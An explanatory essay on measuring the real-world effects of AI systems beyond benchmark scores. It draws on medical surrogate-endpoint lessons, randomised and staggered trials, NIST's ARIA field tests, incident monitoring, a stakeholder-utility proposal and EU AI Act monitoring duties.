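Tests before release compare what two versions of a model produce, but some costs appear only later, when people act on the output, rearrange their work around the system or stop practising a skill. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write summaries of doctors' conversations with patients. Testers can grade the summaries, but *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that the hospital's buyer may care more about clinicians' time, patients' health and running costs, which the grades do not cover.

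The effect of an error also depends on what people do next. They may notice a false statement, believe it, correct it or carry it into later decisions (*Real-World AI Evaluation*, 2026). If a doctor checks every summary, a wrong dose only wastes a minute of the doctor's time, but if nobody checks, the patient may take it. Other harms build up over many conversations. *CIRCLE* (2026) gives the example of "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that some people develop during heavy chatbot use, and attributes it to the pattern of interaction over time rather than to any single reply. A test that marks replies one at a time could therefore miss it.

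### Heart drugs that improved the wrong measurement

Medical researchers often use surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood tests or heart tracings that stand in for outcomes patients care about. McCredie and Scales (2016) explain in *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research* that early studies of a treatment typically use surrogates, and larger trials then measure outcomes such as survival. A benchmark score plays a similar role to a surrogate endpoint for an AI system.

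After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats in the heart's lower chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. Doctors therefore expected that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, and then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to receive a drug or a placebo. By the surrogate endpoint, the treatment had already worked for everyone in the comparison. Enrolment began at 27 clinical centres in June 1987, and the trial stopped using two of its drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a listing of the study. Too many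 patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused these deaths, but random assignment established that they did. Without a placebo group, doctors might have blamed the deaths on the original heart attacks.

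*Narrow therapeutic index drugs* argues that the added risk from flecainide does not extend to people whose irregular rhythm starts above the heart's lower chambers, but its evidence comes from patients who were not randomised.

A smaller trial nearly missed a similar harm. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, another drug of this type, to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. Within six weeks, nine patients on the drug had died, against one on the placebo. Among the patients who could still be examined in week six, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. Cowley and colleagues called the drug effective against arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to assess survival. The favourable arrhythmia figures left out the patients who had died, because their hearts could no longer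 be monitored. Studies of AI also lose participants, usually because the participants stop using the system.

### Trials with a later test

The AI equivalent of the heart trial randomly assigns people to work with or without a system, then tests everyone without it some time later. This can establish that the system caused a change in ability. In the school trial in Turkey, a short example of this design, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse in the exam. The trial needed about fifty classes, and its results appeared the year after the lessons. Some pupils also learned less than they would have without the trial.

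Such trials must be large, and therefore expensive, to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group. For a difference of 0.2, that is 400 per group, or 800 in all. If they assign whole classes rather than individual pupils, they must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the correlation between classmates' results. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 2,320 pupils.

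The main threat is that people drop out before the later test. Suppose 100 pupils practise with AI and would average 55 in the exam, against 60 for pupils without AI. If the 20 weakest AI users, who would have averaged 35, don't turn up, the other 80 average 60 and the results show no harm. METR's second coding trial had a related problem. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI.

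### Staggered rollouts

An organisation that can't withhold a system for long can introduce it to different teams at different times and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. The company that doubled its merged pull requests offers a comparison of this kind. The comparison took little extra work because the company already kept the records, but the main estimates describe use ten months after the announcement. The main threat to its conclusions is that developers chose when to start, which randomly assigning the start dates would prevent.

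Two other problems would remain. Developers review one another's code, so a programmer who doesn't have AI yet may already be reading extra code from colleagues who do. The cost then rises in both groups, and the difference between them understates it. Organisations can reduce this problem by assigning whole teams that share little work. The comparison also ends when the last team starts. If four hospital wards start three months apart, the first has used the system for nine months when the last one gets it, so if a loss of skill takes a year to emerge, no ward without the system would be left for comparison.

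### Field tests and the ARIA programme

In a field test, people use a system for realistic tasks while researchers record what happens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran one in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal around someone's diet, and plan a trip. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

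The pilot tested applications at three levels. Model testing used prepared prompts, red teaming asked people to make the application break its rules, and field testing asked people to use it normally. Annotators assessed 508 conversations, human testers filled in questionnaires, and NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

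| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. In all three rows the overall score equals the highest of the other scores, so a good result at one level did not cancel out a bad one. Application A looked almost free of risk on prepared prompts but less so with people. Application C looked riskier on prepared prompts than with people, perhaps because the prompts combined nut allergies, coeliac disease and a request for raw meat, a combination few testers would think of.

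In the field tests, users' answers implied less risk than annotators' answers for the trip (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal (2.03 against 3.56), but more risk for the television task. Users and annotators answered different questions, so the lower figures are only a hint that people overlook problems.

NIST dated the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* May 2024 and published the results in November 2025, which is slow for a pilot with seven annotators and 1,582 annotations. The main threat to the pilot's conclusions is that a short, artificial session may not resemble ordinary use. ARIA's field tests involve people but do not follow them over time. The questionnaire asks how likely they are to cook the recommended meal or take the trip, not whether they later did so or how it turned out.

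ARIA is not a certification scheme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST has since produced guidance for other evaluators, including an ARIA planning manual listed on its publications page and dated 18 September 2026. A separate draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments and was open for comment until 6 October. Both documents are guides to evaluating a system, not studies of what happened to its users.

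### Monitoring and incident reports

Even a good trial can miss a rare harm. If 1,000 people try a system and none suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Among a million users, that would be 3,000 people. Only records from widespread use can reveal such a harm, after some people have already suffered it.

Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a 2021 study of the Epic Sepsis model, which warns hospital staff about patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation and was already widely used, but the study found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases. It also raised alerts for 18% of patients, so staff would have had about 180 alerts to look into for every 1,000 patients.

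Monitoring can reuse existing records, but someone has to link them. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers are expected to track whether a product remains stable, and hospitals to track its effect on clinical work. Separate organisations may then hold the product and patient records, with privacy rules limiting what they can share.

The main problem with drawing conclusions from monitoring is uncertainty about the cause. Mondal and Bhardwaj note that surveillance may reveal a clinical failure without showing whether it came from the model, the way clinicians used it or the local routine. Users also change their requests as they gain experience. *Real-World AI Evaluation* warns that feedback buttons suffer from survivorship bias. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 30 of the dissatisfied ones leave, the satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 86% even though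 no one has become more satisfied.

Incident reports describe single events, including harm to people who never used the system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) mentions an AI-generated image that led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, after which the American stock market briefly fell. Such a report can appear within hours and takes little effort to file, though investigating one can be expensive, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. A report can show that a harm is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported or how many uses caused no trouble. A rise in reports after a new release may mean more harm, more users or more attention from journalists.

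### Three layers of evaluation

These methods measure different things, and Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three layers for organising them. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the system and its outputs. At the human interaction layer, they study people using it, and at the systemic impact layer, its effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. For misinformation, they would ask how often the model states falsehoods, whether users believe them, and whether public trust in shared sources of information declines.

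The layers have no fixed order, and evaluators can work on all three at once. Weidinger and colleagues include local systems such as a clinic in the third layer, as well as society as a whole. The lost learning in the Turkish school belongs to the second layer, and the extra reviewing at the software company belongs to the third. ARIA's pilot covered the first two layers.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) still called the evaluation of AI insufficient and recommended drawing lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals.

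*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers report little even on social effects they can assess without studying users. The review searched 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers, for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of data workers. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias and unequal performance better, but only developers have authoritative figures for costs and labour. The review left out effects on people and society that depend on deployment, so it can't show how much evaluation in the two outer layers has grown since 2023.

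### Utility as a change in what people can do

Mondal and Bhardwaj's proposal of May 2026, SCU-GenEval, puts the person at the centre of the measurement. (SCU stands for "stakeholder-centered utility".) They define utility as

U = C(after) − C(before)

where C is a list of measures of what one kind of person can do towards one goal in one setting. "Before" can mean the person's ability before using the AI or their unaided ability at the same moment. Suppose an engineer could solve 50 of 100 problems at the start, and a year later solves 70 with AI and 45 without. The assistance is worth 25 problems now, but unaided ability has fallen by 5.

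The proposal has four stages:

1. List the groups of people whom the system affects, and their goals.
2. Define the ability that each goal requires and choose a valid measure of it.
3. Predict how the AI could change that ability over time, for instance through lack of practice or too much trust in its suggestions.
4. Compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together, follow them over time, and report each group separately.

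In Mondal and Bhardwaj's example, an organisation is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The vendor reports a benchmark score of 89% and says that engineers complete tickets 32% faster. The four stages instead give a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. If the organisation had 3,000 seniors, 1,800 juniors and 200 security reviewers, the average would be about +0.11, which looks like a reason to buy.

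DevAssist and its results are imaginary. The example shows what a useful report might contain, but it doesn't show that the method would produce one. It is also unclear how +0.4 for a senior engineer compares with −0.5 for security review, so an average like this one raises the same problem of how to weight the parts as any other combined score.

The evidence for the proposal has a similar gap. Mondal and Bhardwaj support it with their 28 cases of failure, and they answer the objection about expense by saying that the harm in such cases far exceeds the cost of an evaluation. But an organisation also has to pay to evaluate harmless systems, and a list of failures doesn't show what proportion of systems are harmful. Suppose each evaluation costs $200,000 and prevents $2 million of harm when a system is harmful. Evaluating 20 systems costs $4 million, which is worthwhile if four of them are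 harmful but not if only one is.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The provider generally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

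These duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other safety laws already cover.

Even then, the rules will miss many of the harms that benchmarks don't measure. A coding assistant or a shop's support chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, and a gradual loss of skill is unlikely to qualify as a serious incident. A company can also comply without learning much about its users. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when a system's operating data can support a claim about how well it works. For example, a log might show that a person approved every decision, but not whether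 they read any of them.

### When the model changes before the study ends

Developers may replace a model several times before a year-long study of it ends. A buyer choosing a system today can fairly object that the Turkish trial and METR's first coding trial tested much older tools.

Researchers can respond by reusing a study's design. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that organisations register the groups, measures, comparisons and timetable in a standard format before deployment. The next study can start sooner, and its results are easier to compare with the last. METR's second coding trial shows the limit of this approach, because both the tools and developers' attitudes to working without AI had changed by then.

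Early indicators could shorten the wait if researchers check them against later outcomes. Extra heartbeats seemed a sensible indicator until researchers counted deaths in the trial. Practice scores would have been similarly misleading at the Turkish school, where they rose with both AI tools but exam results rose with neither. Researchers therefore need several trials that measure both the indicator and the outcome, because a correlation between them does not show whether tools that improve the indicator also improve the outcome.

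Mondal and Bhardwaj also suggest simulating users with language models, which could take days instead of months. They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that a simulator may share the tested system's blind spots, and they would first calibrate the simulator against data from real deployments. Post-training has also been found to make models slightly worse at predicting people's choices, which is another reason for calibration.

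A third response is to keep measuring. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) recommends registries, repeated reviews and "living" syntheses, which researchers update as new results arrive. An organisation could also randomly assign some teams to use an AI service for a year, including every update, and others to work without it. This would measure the effect of the changing service the organisation is buying, though it would not show which version helped or harmed.

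Reiter would like to see more measurement of real-world impact but suspects that it won't happen soon. In the meantime, an organisation can take the cheaper step of recording the relevant costs before it introduces a system. The shop could start counting calls to its warehouse a few months before it changes its chatbot.
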